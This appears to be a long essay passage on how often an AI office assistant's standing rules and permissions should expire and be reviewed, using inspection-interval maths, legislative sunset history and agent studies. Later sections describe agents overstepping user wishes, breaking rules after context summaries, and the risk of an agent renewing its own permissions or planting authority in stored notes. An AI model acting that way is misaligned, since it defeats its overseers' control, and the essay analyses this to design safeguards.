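Some restrictions do serious harm if they continue after the reason for them has ended. Suppose an office disputes an electricity bill and the manager tells the AI assistant, "Do not pay Northside Electric." The two sides settle a week later, and the manager forgets the rule. The assistant leaves the next bills unpaid, without mentioning them, until the company cuts off the power. The manager got no reminder because the rule told the assistant not to pay, rather than to ask before paying.

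A one-month expiry date would have prevented this. But if the dispute had lasted six weeks, the same date would have allowed a payment the office was still contesting. "Ask me before paying Northside Electric" avoids both problems because each new bill prompts the manager to reconsider. If a flat ban is necessary, it needs an earlier review than a rule that requires asking first.

A permission can also be too important to lapse, because going back to asking is safe only if someone will answer before the action is due. Suppose the assistant may pay the monthly insurance premium without asking, and this permission expires while the manager is travelling. The assistant asks, nobody answers, and the office loses its insurance.

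An AI assistant's permission to pay insurance premiums should continue if a renewal request goes unanswered, but it should be restricted to a named insurer and a maximum amount to limit the harm if it becomes outdated. Alternatively, the permission could have a run-off period that lets the assistant make one more payment after the expiry date. US surveillance law provides a longer run-off period for collection under Section 702.

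The general rule still holds, but these cases show its limits. The manager has to compare the harm from a lapse with the harm from an outdated rule, and consider whether anyone would notice either in time.

### The best interval between reviews

Sunset clauses and review clauses both need a date. Frequent reviews waste time, but outdated rules stay in force if reviews are rare. Engineers have the same problem with equipment whose failures show up only on inspection, such as backup generators. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) describes the best-known model, by Barlow and colleagues, which is used to find the schedule with the lowest combined cost of inspections and undetected failures.

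A simple model works for standing rules. Let *k* be the cost of one review and *T* the number of weeks between reviews, so reviews cost *k*/*T* a week. Let *r* be the chance that a rule goes stale in any given week, and *c* the weekly cost of a stale rule.

The chance that a rule goes stale between two reviews is about *rT*. If this is equally likely to happen at any point in the interval, the rule stays stale for an average of *T*/2 weeks before the next review. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives the same average for undetected failures in machines. The expected cost per interval is therefore *rT* × *c* × *T*/2, and dividing by *T* gives the cost per week:

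weekly cost ≈ *k*/*T* + *rcT*/2

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval:

*T* = √(2*k* / *rc*)

At this interval the two terms are equal. Kaio and Osaki attribute the approximation behind this result to Keller, whose method treats inspections as a continuous rate. The same square root appears in computing, where programs save their progress during long calculations in case of an error. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) likewise finds that waste is lowest when the time spent saving equals the expected time spent redoing lost work.

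Suppose a review takes two minutes, a rule has a 2 per cent chance of going stale each week, and a stale rule wastes five minutes a week. The best interval between reviews is then √(4/0.1), or 6.3 weeks, and each rule takes up a total of 0.63 minutes a week. For 39 rules, the median number of instructions in Chakrabarti's sample of instruction files, that comes to about 25 minutes a week, half spent on reviews and half lost to rules that go stale between them.

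These numbers are illustrative. The closest measurement comes from Ghimire and Damian, who found that about 1 per cent of correct file locations went stale each month. At that rate, roughly 0.23 per cent a week, the interval would lengthen to about 19 weeks if the other figures stayed the same.

### How much precision the interval needs

A rough estimate of the best interval is good enough. *How Often Should a Machine be Inspected?* (Baker, 1990) gives the example of a machine that earns $1,000 a day and has a 1 per cent chance of failing each day. An inspection costs $100 and a repair $5,000. Inspecting every 4.66 days is best, with an average profit of $906 a day. Inspecting every ten days still yields $894 a day, while inspecting daily yields $845.

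The office would also lose little by reviewing its rules less often. Reviewing each rule every 13 weeks instead of every 6.3 would raise the time lost per rule from 0.63 to 0.80 minutes a week, so the manager can round the interval to a convenient number of months. A change in the staleness rate also has a limited effect on the best interval, because of the square root. When Baker's machine becomes twice as likely to fail, the best interval falls by about a quarter, to 3.41 days.

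The formula is an approximation that works best when the interval is much shorter than a rule's typical life, which is 50 weeks at these figures. Baker warns that such approximations have limited validity and provides an exact equation. For the office, the exact equation gives 6.6 weeks instead of 6.3, so the approximation's error is small here.

It is less safe to assume, as the formula does, that the staleness rate is constant and each rule is independent. A change of accounting software, for example, could make ten rules stale on the same day. Kaio and Osaki's method allows the failure rate to vary and schedules more frequent inspections when failures are more likely. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* also offers a schedule that minimises the worst result when the probability of failure is unknown. A big change in the office is a good reason to review the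 affected rules immediately.

The formula also suits small, steady losses better than rare disasters. A permission that wastes five minutes a week is easy to include, but one that might once lead to a $10,000 fraud is much harder because *c* then depends on a probability that nobody knows.

### If reviews miss stale rules

So far, every review finds every stale rule. Let *q* be the chance that a review notices one. On average it takes 1/*q* reviews. The first comes after about *T*/2 weeks and each later one adds *T* weeks, so the rule stays stale for an average of *T*(1/*q* − 1/2) weeks. The weekly cost becomes:

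weekly cost ≈ *k*/*T* + *rcT*(1/*q* − 1/2)

Kaio and Osaki derive an equivalent factor for imperfect inspections. If the manager notices a stale rule only one time in four, the term in brackets rises from 0.5 to 3.5. The best interval falls to 2.4 weeks, and the total time rises to 1.67 minutes per rule each week, or about 65 minutes for 39 rules.

This answer is mathematically right but probably unwise. The manager would face about sixteen reviews a week instead of six, and would probably pay less attention to each. The formula leaves out this effect because it holds *q* constant.

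Improving the reviews is a better use of the time. Suppose the manager glanced at each rule for 30 seconds and caught one stale rule in four. Even with the best interval between glances, the manager would lose 0.84 minutes a week, compared with 0.63 for a two-minute review that catches every stale rule. Glancing would save time only if each glance took less than 17 seconds. This helps explain why bulk renewal is a poor choice even though each decision takes almost no time.

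Kaio and Osaki also find that when inspections are imperfect, the first interval should be longer than the later ones, because the equipment works at the start but may have an undetected fault after an inspection. In one of their examples, the first inspection comes after 15.1 units of time and later ones come every 13.4. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* extends this kind of analysis to any pattern of failure and to inspections that take time.

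A new rule may deserve less trust than new equipment. More than half of the wrong locations that Ghimire and Damian confirmed had been wrong from the start, so the assistant should check a description when the manager first gives it, before any interval begins.

### If renewal requests go unanswered

Under a sunset clause, a rule that the manager still wants can also lapse if the manager misses a renewal request. Suppose the manager misses one request in five, and a wrongful lapse takes 60 minutes to notice and fix. Each expiry date then adds an expected 12 minutes to the two-minute review, so *k* becomes 14. This raises the best interval to about 17 weeks and the expected time lost to 1.67 minutes a week. Baker's exact equation gives 19 weeks, because the approximation is less accurate at longer intervals.

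Missed requests and poor reviews therefore push the interval in opposite directions. If the office had both problems at these rates, the interval would return to 6.3 weeks, but each rule would take 4.4 minutes a week, or nearly three hours for 39 rules. This slightly overstates the time, since some missed requests would end rules that were already stale. A reasonable interval doesn't show that the process is working.

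The model also applies to a review clause, under which a missed request only postpones the check. If the manager misses one request in five but otherwise reviews carefully, *q* is 0.8 and the best interval is about five weeks. The time lost is then 0.77 minutes a week, less than half the time lost under the sunset clause.

The result depends heavily on how much time a wrongful lapse wastes. Let *m* be the share of requests that the manager misses. At their best intervals, the two clauses take the same total time when a wrongful lapse wastes 2*k*/(1 − *m*), which is five minutes here. If it wastes less, the sunset clause takes less time overall. A lapse of the printer permission could easily fall below five minutes, because it leads only to a short question. A lapse of the $500 restriction would exceed that limit, since a single wrong payment would take far longer to sort out.

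This comparison assumes that each request is missed independently. But a manager who has stopped reading requests misses all of them, and stale rules with only a review clause then stay in force indefinitely, while those with an expiry date still lapse. This is a strong reason to put an expiry date on any permission that could do serious damage, even if renewing it is a nuisance.

### How lawmakers chose their numbers

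Lawmakers have seldom calculated how long a law should last, but Jefferson did in one of the earliest arguments for expiring laws. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, he argued that the dead have no right to bind the living, so a law should last only until half the adults alive when it passed have died.

Jefferson estimated how long laws should last from a table of 23,994 deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon. A society with that many births every year would have 348,417 people over 21. Half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He rejected the objection that each generation could repeal old laws, because factions, bribery and unequal representation often prevent repeal.

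Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* in February 1790 that the principle was great but often unworkable. He argued that a constitution with an end date might leave the country without a government. Some debts, such as those taken on to resist an invasion, benefit later generations, so those generations should help repay them. If ordinary laws expired, most property rights would end with them unless legislators renewed the laws in time. Property would also lose value as the expiry date approached.

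Madison's solution was tacit assent, which treats people as agreeing to existing laws unless they object. He still thought expiry useful in particular cases. He accepted that an expiry date protects better than repeal "agst. oppression", because legislative obstacles can block a repeal. But the same obstacles can also block the renewal of laws that people need, so he called expiry "an insecure provision agst. anarchy". The printer permission and the $500 restriction differ in a similar way.

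Jefferson's 19 years is based on how long the people who accepted a law remain alive, while the interval formula is based on how quickly a rule becomes outdated. The office needs to consider both, because a manager may leave while all the rules are still accurate, and the successor will inherit instructions they never chose. A change of principal should therefore prompt a review of every rule, however recently it was last reviewed.

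Lawmakers later adjusted lifetimes to the workload. By 1982 Stephens was advising states that were extending reviews to more kinds of agency to consider eight or ten years, instead of Common Cause's original six or eight, with earlier reviews where needed. Under the formula, the interval grows with the square root of the cost of a review, so Colorado's move from six years to ten would make sense if reviews cost about 2.8 times as much as expected.

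Another way to cope is to make each review quicker. Montana's auditors found that long background sections were informative but not essential, so they developed a shorter cost analysis and a simple decision chart. This helps only if the quicker review still catches the serious problems.

Overloaded reviewers may also have a fixed amount of time for reviews. If the manager spends only five minutes a week reviewing 39 rules, and each review takes two minutes, each rule comes up about every 16 weeks. But the manager shouldn't give every rule the same interval, because a mistake in the payment limit could cost much more than a mistake about toner.

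### Lifetimes already in use for agents

Some AI products already set lifetimes for the information they store, though their makers explain why it expires more often than why they chose a particular period. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, stores facts about a project and its users' preferences. When GitHub (2026) announced the feature in January 2026, memories expired automatically after 28 days. According to its current documentation, GitHub deletes memories that have gone unused for 28 days, and the timer may restart when Copilot successfully validates and uses one.

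Each fact about a project comes with a reference to the code that supports it. Copilot checks the reference before relying on the fact, so any fact renewed through use has been checked against the code. Copilot judges for itself whether a user's preference still applies.

A timer based on disuse would work badly for some of the office's rules. If no invoice over $500 came in for a month, the assistant would lose the restriction before the next one arrived. An assistant that booked travel every week, on the other hand, might keep renewing the fare preference long after refundable tickets had stopped being worth the price.

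A single fixed lifetime has problems too. tianpan.co's *Your Agent's Memory Needs a Garbage Collector* points out that a 30-day limit deletes an old fact that is still true and keeps a three-week-old fact that became false yesterday. It still recommends a limit as a backstop, because a limit restricts how long a false memory planted by an attacker can survive. *Your Agent's Memory Should Expire by Default* proposes different lifetimes for different kinds of memory: minutes or hours for notes on a current task, days or weeks for observations about how work is done, and longer for user preferences. Facts from outside sources would have short lifetimes until the agent checked them again. These ranges seem sensible, but the article offers no measurements to support them.

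Anthropic has changed the expiry limit for Claude Code's recurring tasks from three days to seven. Classmethod's *Regular task automation*, which tested an earlier version, quotes the three-day limit. Anthropic gives the same reason for both limits but does not explain why it chose seven.

The limit also doesn't apply where supervision is weakest. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* explains that session tasks run only while a session is open and follow that session's settings for permission prompts. Cloud tasks, which last longer, need no open session and run without permission prompts. This is convenient for tasks people still want, but forgotten cloud tasks may be harder to notice.

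The strictest approach to expiry is in payments. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for purchases by AI agents. Before an agent shops alone, the user signs a "mandate", a digital document that sets limits such as the allowed sellers, items and budget. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends giving each mandate the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task. An example mandate in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lasts one hour.

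The mandate contains the spending limits, so they expire together with the permission to spend. A seller who is unsure whether a purchase meets the conditions can require the user to return and approve it. A permission to pay invoices up to $500 is safe in the same way when the software otherwise requires approval.

AP2's advice works well for a single purchase with a clear end. It is less helpful for an instruction to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, which could take months, and least helpful for reordering printer supplies, which the office will always need. An open-ended permission still needs a time limit based on how soon it is likely to become outdated.

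### Suggested lifetimes

The following lifetimes for the office assistant's rules are starting points, based on the likely effect of a lapse and rough figures from the interval formula.

| Kind of rule | Suggested lifetime | Reason | Measurement that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small recurring permission, such as printer supplies | Expires after three months unless renewed | A lapse returns the assistant to asking | Share of lapsed permissions that the manager restores, and the cost of each delay |
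| Large or one-off permission | Expires when the task ends, or on a date soon after its expected finish | A forgotten permission could cause a serious loss | Share of tasks that the expiry interrupts |
| Restriction that requires a question, such as the $500 limit | Continues, with a review every six months | A lapse could be costly and hard to notice | Share of requests that the manager approves without changes |
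| Restriction that forbids an action | Continues, with a review every month | The assistant's silence gives the manager no reminder | Number of useful actions that the ban prevented |
| Preference, such as refundable fares | After three months, the assistant asks at the next relevant task | Wishes and prices change, but the assistant shouldn't guess | Extra cost of following the preference, compared with the losses it prevents |
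| Description, such as the invoice folder | The assistant checks it at each use, or every four months if a person must check | A check by the assistant costs almost nothing | Share of checks that find an error |

The printer permission gets three months because it goes stale more slowly than in the earlier example. Suppose the chance of its going stale is 1 per cent each week, and a stale permission still wastes five minutes a week. If a wrongful lapse also wastes five minutes and the manager misses one request in five, each date takes up three minutes in total. The formula then gives 11 weeks. The insurance permission is an exception because it should continue after an unanswered request.

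The $500 limit can wait longer because it probably changes slowly and each approval reminds the manager of it. With a staleness rate of 0.5 per cent a week and a loss of two minutes a week, the formula gives 20 weeks, and rounding this to six months loses almost no extra time. If the manager approves every request for six months without changes, the limit may be too low. But it could also be deterring false invoices or catching a rare mistake, so the manager should look at the payments before raising it.

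On the earlier figures, the rule on refundable fares would again come up for review after about 11 weeks. Those figures are a 30 per cent chance that the rule becomes wasteful (here, within a year), a loss of $600 a year if it does, and a five-minute review, assuming the manager's time is worth $60 an hour. An outdated preference about the font in a report does little harm, so its review could easily wait a year.

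The rule about the 2025 folder has a more obvious expiry date. The office will probably start a new folder in January, and the manager could have said so when giving the rule. When the manager knows what will make a rule obsolete, the rule should end with that event. A calendar date is useful mainly as a fallback in case nobody notices the event.

After a few reviews, the office can replace these guesses with its own figures. At a staleness rate of 2 per cent a week, about 23 per cent of rules should be stale by a three-month review. If careful reviews find only 6 per cent, the true rate is about a quarter as high and the best interval between reviews is twice as long. But a manager who rushes the review would also find few stale rules, so a colleague could recheck a small sample, without seeing the manager's answers, before the office decides to wait longer.

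## Checking, renewing and ending an AI agent's rules

An expiry date on a rule only helps if somebody reviews the rule well when the date arrives. The office assistant can do most of the preparation, because it has a record of when it used each rule, but the manager has to decide which rules to renew.

Suppose the assistant's permission to reorder printer supplies expires on 31 March. In mid-March, the assistant reminds the manager of the date. It counts the orders it has placed, checks that the office still has the same printer and notes any order that went wrong. It then asks the manager whether to keep the permission for another three months, change it or end it. If the manager doesn't answer, the permission lapses. The assistant records the result in every case.

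Some failures seen in legislatures are unlikely here. Nobody can hold up the toner permission to win a concession on something else, as happened with the Texas Medical Board's renewal. But a single person can still renew a rule in a hurry, without evidence or without reading the question.

### Notice before the date

Israeli legislators sometimes received the data on a temporary law on the morning of the debate. A manager who first hears about the printer permission on its last afternoon, with an order waiting, is in the same position. The notice should arrive early enough that a manager who is away can still respond after returning. Two weeks would cover most holidays, and the assistant can send a reminder a few days before the permission expires.

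If the manager wrote all the rules on the day the office installed the assistant, every rule with a three-month lifetime would come up for renewal at once. A manager facing dozens of questions is as likely to answer "keep everything" as Alabama's legislators were when they voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours. Staggering the first renewal dates prevents this. With 39 rules and an interval of 13 weeks, the manager would get three questions a week. Rules that affect each other should still come up together.

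The best time to ask about some rules is during the work they apply to. If the assistant asks about refundable fares while booking a trip, the manager can see what the refundable ticket costs and how likely the trip is to go ahead.

### The evidence the assistant gathers

Gathering evidence before the decision helps prevent routine renewal, which is as easy for one manager to fall into as for a parliament. The assistant can easily produce usage figures like those in the Irish minister's yearly report by logging every task in which a rule applied. If the assistant never used a permission, that is a good reason to end the permission. Lack of use is a much weaker reason to end a restriction, because a rule like the $500 limit may matter only in the one month when a false invoice arrives.

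The log should also list anything that conflicted with a rule, such as an invoice filed outside the 2025 folder. Agents can do this reliably if told to. In Xu and Wu's experiment, both agents reported the conflicts they found in every run that included an instruction to do so.

The assistant should then check whether the facts behind the rule still hold. Copilot does this by rereading the code that supports each fact it has stored about a project. If the code contradicts a fact, Copilot is supposed to store a corrected version. It also stores the reason each fact matters. GitHub (2026) tested the method by planting false facts that cited irrelevant or missing code, and reports that the agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the facts. A false fact that cited real code but misdescribed it would be a harder test, because missing code is easy to notice.

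The assistant could check the invoice folder the same way, by opening it. It can't learn from any file whether the manager still thinks refundable fares are worth the money, so for that rule it can only gather prices and cancellations and then ask the manager.

### What agents check when they can't check everything

An agent with many rules can't check all of them before every decision. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested which ones agents choose to check. Each agent had to respond to a competitor's price cuts and inherited six one-line memories from earlier work. Each memory linked to the record it came from, but the agent could open only two records before deciding.

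One memory concerned a targeted discount, which was a tempting response to the price cuts. The experiment varied three things:

- The memory either stated that the discount had hurt customer retention and must not be used again, or left this out.
- The record behind the prohibition was either still current, or a newer record had withdrawn it. An agent that opened the old record would see the newer one too.
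- The agent either received the two records it had chosen, or the software assigned one of the two checks to the discount memory or to another memory picked at random.

Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI each went through every combination 25 times, for 1,800 runs. Agents chose to check the memory in only 20 per cent of runs when it stated the prohibition, compared with 67 per cent when it left the prohibition out. The experiment doesn't establish why, but a firm prohibition may have seemed settled.

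When the prohibition was out of date, agents that chose their own checks still followed it in 116 of 150 runs, almost entirely because they hadn't opened the right record. They followed the newer rule in all 32 runs where they opened that record, but in only 2 of the other 118.

When the software assigned one of the two checks to the outdated rule, decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. When the prohibition was still valid, the assigned check changed almost nothing, so the improvement probably came from what the record contained. Six further runs, including a purchasing scenario and ten other models, produced gains of 61 to 89 percentage points.

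These gains measure the benefit of checking the right rule. Nakayashiki knew in advance which rule was outdated, so the study doesn't show how an office could identify one. The study also didn't test simply labeling a rule "critical". The closest condition was an instruction that singled out the outdated rule, which raised the share of agents that checked it by 98 percentage points.

A more practical instruction was for agents to prefer memories that stated a limit on an action they were considering. With six memories that now included three prohibitions, one of them outdated, this raised correct decisions from 16 of 150 to all 150. An instruction to check the oldest memories first had no effect. Showing the date of the latest record beside each memory didn't measurably help either.

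The perfect score is partly due to the set-up. Agents could check two of the three prohibitions, and the outdated one limited the most tempting action. With only one check, agents given the instruction found the outdated rule 44 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for picking a prohibition at random. The problem also shrinks when agents have more checks, as those that could open four of the six records found the outdated rule 89 per cent of the time without any help.

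Still, a standing instruction to first check any rule that limits the current task would suit the office. Suppose the assistant still has the rule "Do not pay Northside Electric", although the manager settled the dispute by email a month ago. When it prepares the week's payments, it may check the bills it plans to pay but never look into the ban. With the instruction, it would check the ban against the manager's emails. This would take little time, because few of the 39 rules would apply to any one task.

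### Whether the manager reads the question

If the assistant offered only "yes" and "no", the manager could not amend a permission, just as British MPs could not amend the Coronavirus Act's temporary provisions. The assistant should therefore write out a specific change for the manager to accept, such as keeping the printer permission but limiting each order to $150.

A well-written question doesn't help if the person answering it doesn't read it. The best evidence on whether people read such questions comes from permission prompts. Claude Code can ask its users to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, and its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a figure of 93 per cent. Most of the commands are probably harmless, just as most expiring laws may deserve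 renewal, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

Anthropic separated the two explanations with an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the time early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of the time after 50 or more prompts.

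The testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, which replaces most of the prompts with an automated check. Low stakes don't easily explain why the refusal rate fell during a session, though it may have fallen partly because people who click quickly reach more prompts. The most likely explanation is that people stop reading the prompts. If so, they would also pay less attention to frequent renewal questions, an effect the interval formula leaves out.

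People can also switch off questions if they get too many. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had either bypassed permission prompts altogether or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A manager tired of renewing the printer permission might make it permanent, as Parliament did with Britain's antiterrorism powers after 26 years of renewals.

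Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, however. Plans may contain more mistakes than single commands, but they also appear less often and give the reader something definite to disagree with. A renewal question can share both features.

Three renewal questions a week would add little to the dozens or hundreds of permission decisions that some programmers make in a day. They should look different from permission prompts and arrive separately, or the manager will probably click through them the same way. The question about the printer permission could show that the assistant placed four orders for $310 in total and that one cartridge didn't fit the new printer, which would give the manager a reason to choose "change".

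The office could also use Anthropic's method to check whether the manager is paying attention. The assistant could occasionally include an obviously obsolete rule, such as permission to buy ribbons for a typewriter the office doesn't own. If the manager keeps it, the office should recheck the manager's other recent answers. The manager should agree to such tests beforehand, and the planted rule must never take effect.

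### What happens when nobody answers

Figures from Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme, show what happens when people don't respond to a renewal request. States normally check once a year whether each person still qualifies. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Congress gave states extra money to keep nearly everyone enrolled. In April 2023 states began removing people again.

A state must first check reliable data it already has, such as income records from a food assistance programme. If the data show that the person qualifies, the state has to renew their cover without asking them for anything. Otherwise it requests more information, and a person who doesn't reply in time loses cover.

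By September 2024 states had completed 89 million of these checks, according to *Medicaid and Children’s Health Insurance*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. They renewed cover in about 62 million cases and ended it in 26.8 million. About 70 per cent of the endings were for procedural reasons such as missing paperwork, and more than 60 per cent of the renewals relied only on data the states already had. *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes*, a study by Tolbert and Corallo (2024) for the health research organisation KFF, found almost the same shares a few months earlier.

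Some of the 19 million no longer qualified, and some may have ignored the letters because they had other insurance, but others lost cover they still needed. About 14 per cent of those who lost full cover between April and December 2023 were back in the programme by March 2024. This is only a rough measure of the mistakes, because some who returned may have become eligible again after a change in income, and others who had qualified all along never came back.

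States that asked fewer people for paperwork tended to remove a smaller share of people. The share of renewals made from existing data ranged from 7 per cent in one state to almost 100 per cent in another. Of the six states that removed the smallest shares of people, five made over 65 per cent of their renewals this way. Other differences also mattered. For example, Maine removed only 8 per cent, but it had paused removals over paperwork for a year.

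North Carolina ended cover over paperwork in about 11 per cent of the cases it checked, compared with 21 per cent nationally. Procedural reasons accounted for 85 per cent of its removals, well above the national share, but that figure looks bad only in isolation, because the state removed just 13 per cent of the people it checked. Tolbert and Corallo put its rate of automatic renewal at 90 per cent or more, so few people could lose cover by missing a letter.

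States could raise that rate quickly. Nationally, the automatic share rose from 57 to 68 per cent in the seventh month, according to KFF's *How Did Medicaid Renewal Outcomes Change During the Unwinding?*. Federal officials had taken action against 29 states that weren't following the rules on automatic renewal, and some states had also changed their procedures.

The office assistant should similarly settle whatever it can from existing evidence and ask the manager only about things that only the manager knows. A rule is in some ways more likely to lapse wrongly when there is a single principal, because nobody else can notice a missed request. The manager's silence should therefore affect each kind of rule differently.

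| Rule | If the manager doesn't answer | What the assistant does next |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to reorder printer supplies | It lapses | Asks before the next order and offers to restore the permission |
| Permission to pay the insurance premium | It continues, for the named insurer and up to the set amount | Asks again before the next premium and alerts a colleague the manager has chosen |
| $500 invoice limit | It continues | Repeats the question with the next large invoice |
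| Ban on paying Northside Electric | It continues | Lists the unpaid bills every week until somebody answers |
| Preference for refundable fares | It continues for the next trip | Shows the extra cost and asks again |
| Invoices in the 2025 folder | It continues only if the folder still holds the latest invoices | Otherwise asks where to file new ones |

A lapse should also be easy to undo. When Montana's Medicaid programme removed someone for procedural reasons, the outcome could still change during a 90-day reconsideration period. The office could keep lapsed permissions on a separate list for 90 days, so that the manager could restore one with a single reply instead of writing it again.

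### Ending a rule everywhere it appears

When the US Congress keeps funding a programme after its authorization expires, the expiry date has little effect. The same could happen in the office if the printer permission expired but its wording stayed in the instruction file.

The software therefore has to remove an expired rule from the instruction file, the agent's notes and the saved permissions. Telling the agent to forget the rule may not be enough. According to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, when a user asks an agent to forget one of Copilot's cloud memories, the agent only downvotes it. The user has to delete it permanently in GitHub's settings.

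Other rules and tasks may depend on the rule that ended. If the office sells its printer, the permission to buy toner no longer has a purpose, and neither does a rule about which cartridges to buy or a weekly task that checks the toner level. North Carolina had the same problem with rules based on statutes that the legislature had repealed.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a memory system that follows such dependencies. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the system marks the old address as superseded. It then follows links to other memories and marks any assumption based on the address, such as the length of the commute, as needing verification. Earlier decisions that relied on such an assumption are kept only as history. Memories that don't depend on the address stay active, even if they're about similar subjects.

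On 100 test cases with 300 questions, the system made 3 errors and the best alternative made 29. Most of the improvement came from a step that checks whether a question assumes something outdated. Without that step, the system got 50 of the 100 such questions wrong instead of 3.

Following the dependencies contributed less. When Wang and colleagues turned this step off, total errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance. Each case had only six older memories, so the model usually saw most of the relevant information anyway. A larger memory would be a better test. The researchers also supplied the dependency links by hand, and nobody has yet shown that a system can find them reliably in ordinary text.

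The manager could avoid that last difficulty by noting in each new rule what it depends on. When the office sells the printer, the assistant can list every rule that depends on it. It should mark those rules for review but leave them in force, because a rule may have a second purpose. For example, the office might use the same supplier limit for paper.

### Keeping a record

Israel's legal databases gave different counts of the temporary laws still in force, and one person can also lose track of rules. The record for each rule should contain its wording, its author, the reason for it, the evidence the manager saw, the decision and the next review date. The reason is the most valuable part because, in Chakrabarti's experiment, recorded reasons let later maintainers remove surplus instructions.

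The old wording is worth keeping too. If a supplier asks why the assistant refused a payment in May, the office needs to know which rule applied then. Wang and colleagues also tested a method that rewrote each outdated memory in place, and it answered 42 per cent of questions about the past correctly. Several methods that kept the earlier text answered all of them correctly.

But Poikarayil and colleagues found that an outdated rule can mislead an agent even when the correction is beside it. The archive should therefore be a separate file that the agent opens only for questions about the past.

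Storing a complete list of current rules outside the conversation also protects against losing rules by accident. Chen (2026) found in *Governance Decay* that agents never broke a rule that was in full view but broke it in 30 per cent of runs after the software summarised a long session to save space. The software can prevent this by re-adding the current rules after every summary.

### Who may renew

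An AI agent that renewed its own permissions or dropped its own restrictions would be judging its own case, as an American president does when renewing a national emergency. This could cause trouble even if the agent didn't seek power, because an agent trained to finish tasks could easily conclude that a permission was still useful or that a limit was slowing down the work.

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, an agent can't renew a permission within a conversation by writing that a manager renewed it. Instructions from OpenAI, developers and users have different levels of authority, and the model's own messages have none. A later message replaces an instruction only if it comes from the same level or a higher one.

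OpenAI also has to decide what happens to an instruction that nobody has withdrawn. If it's unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, while considering how much time has passed. Instructions in a conversation are therefore more like ordinary statutes than temporary ones, although their age still matters.

Stored notes could bypass this protection. Suppose the assistant writes "The manager extended the printer permission to June" in its notes, and the software loads those notes with the user's instructions the next day. The sentence might then carry authority it lacked when the assistant wrote it. To prevent this, each renewal record should link to the manager's reply, and the software should refuse to extend a permission without that link.

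Claude Code's auto mode uses a similar separation. A second model checks risky actions before they run, and by default it blocks the agent from changing its own permission settings. The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the checker to a bad decision.

If the assistant writes the summary of the evidence in a renewal question, it can favour one answer without stating anything false. The Irish police are in a similar position, since they supply most of the evidence about powers they want to keep. The software can reduce the risk of bias by taking the counts directly from the log and always giving the three options in the same neutral wording.

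Past approvals are a poor substitute for an explicit decision to renew a permission. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the checker missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, sometimes because the user had approved something similar before. If the manager approves three toner orders in a row after the permission lapses, the assistant can suggest restoring the permission, but the approvals shouldn't restore it automatically.

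GitHub Copilot lets an agent renew what it has stored, since using a memory can restart its 28-day timer. This works for facts the agent can check against the code, but it would be a bad way to renew permissions, because an assistant allowed to order toner would extend that permission with every order.

The office could let the assistant reduce its own authority but not increase it. The assistant could give up a permission it no longer uses or ask about a $400 invoice that looks odd, but it couldn't extend a permission, raise the $500 limit or lift a ban. It should tell the manager when it gives up a permission, because dropping the insurance permission without warning could be as harmful as misusing it. It can have more freedom to correct descriptions, such as where the invoices are kept, provided it checks the folders first and reports the change.

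In a larger organisation, the decision should go to whoever made the rule or has taken over that person's job. If the finance director set the $500 limit, a reply of "end" from the office manager should have no effect. Otherwise the assistant could get around a rule by asking the person who found the rule most inconvenient whether to renew it.

A second AI model could find defects in the rules and decide which ones an inattentive manager should see first, leaving the manager with fewer questions and more time for each. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, far more than the testers did. A second model would probably also be better than a tired manager at noticing that a rule mentions a printer the office has sold. But while a careful reader can see from a command that it is dangerous, the model couldn't tell from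 the words "Book only refundable fares" whether the manager still wants that rule, so the manager would still have to decide.
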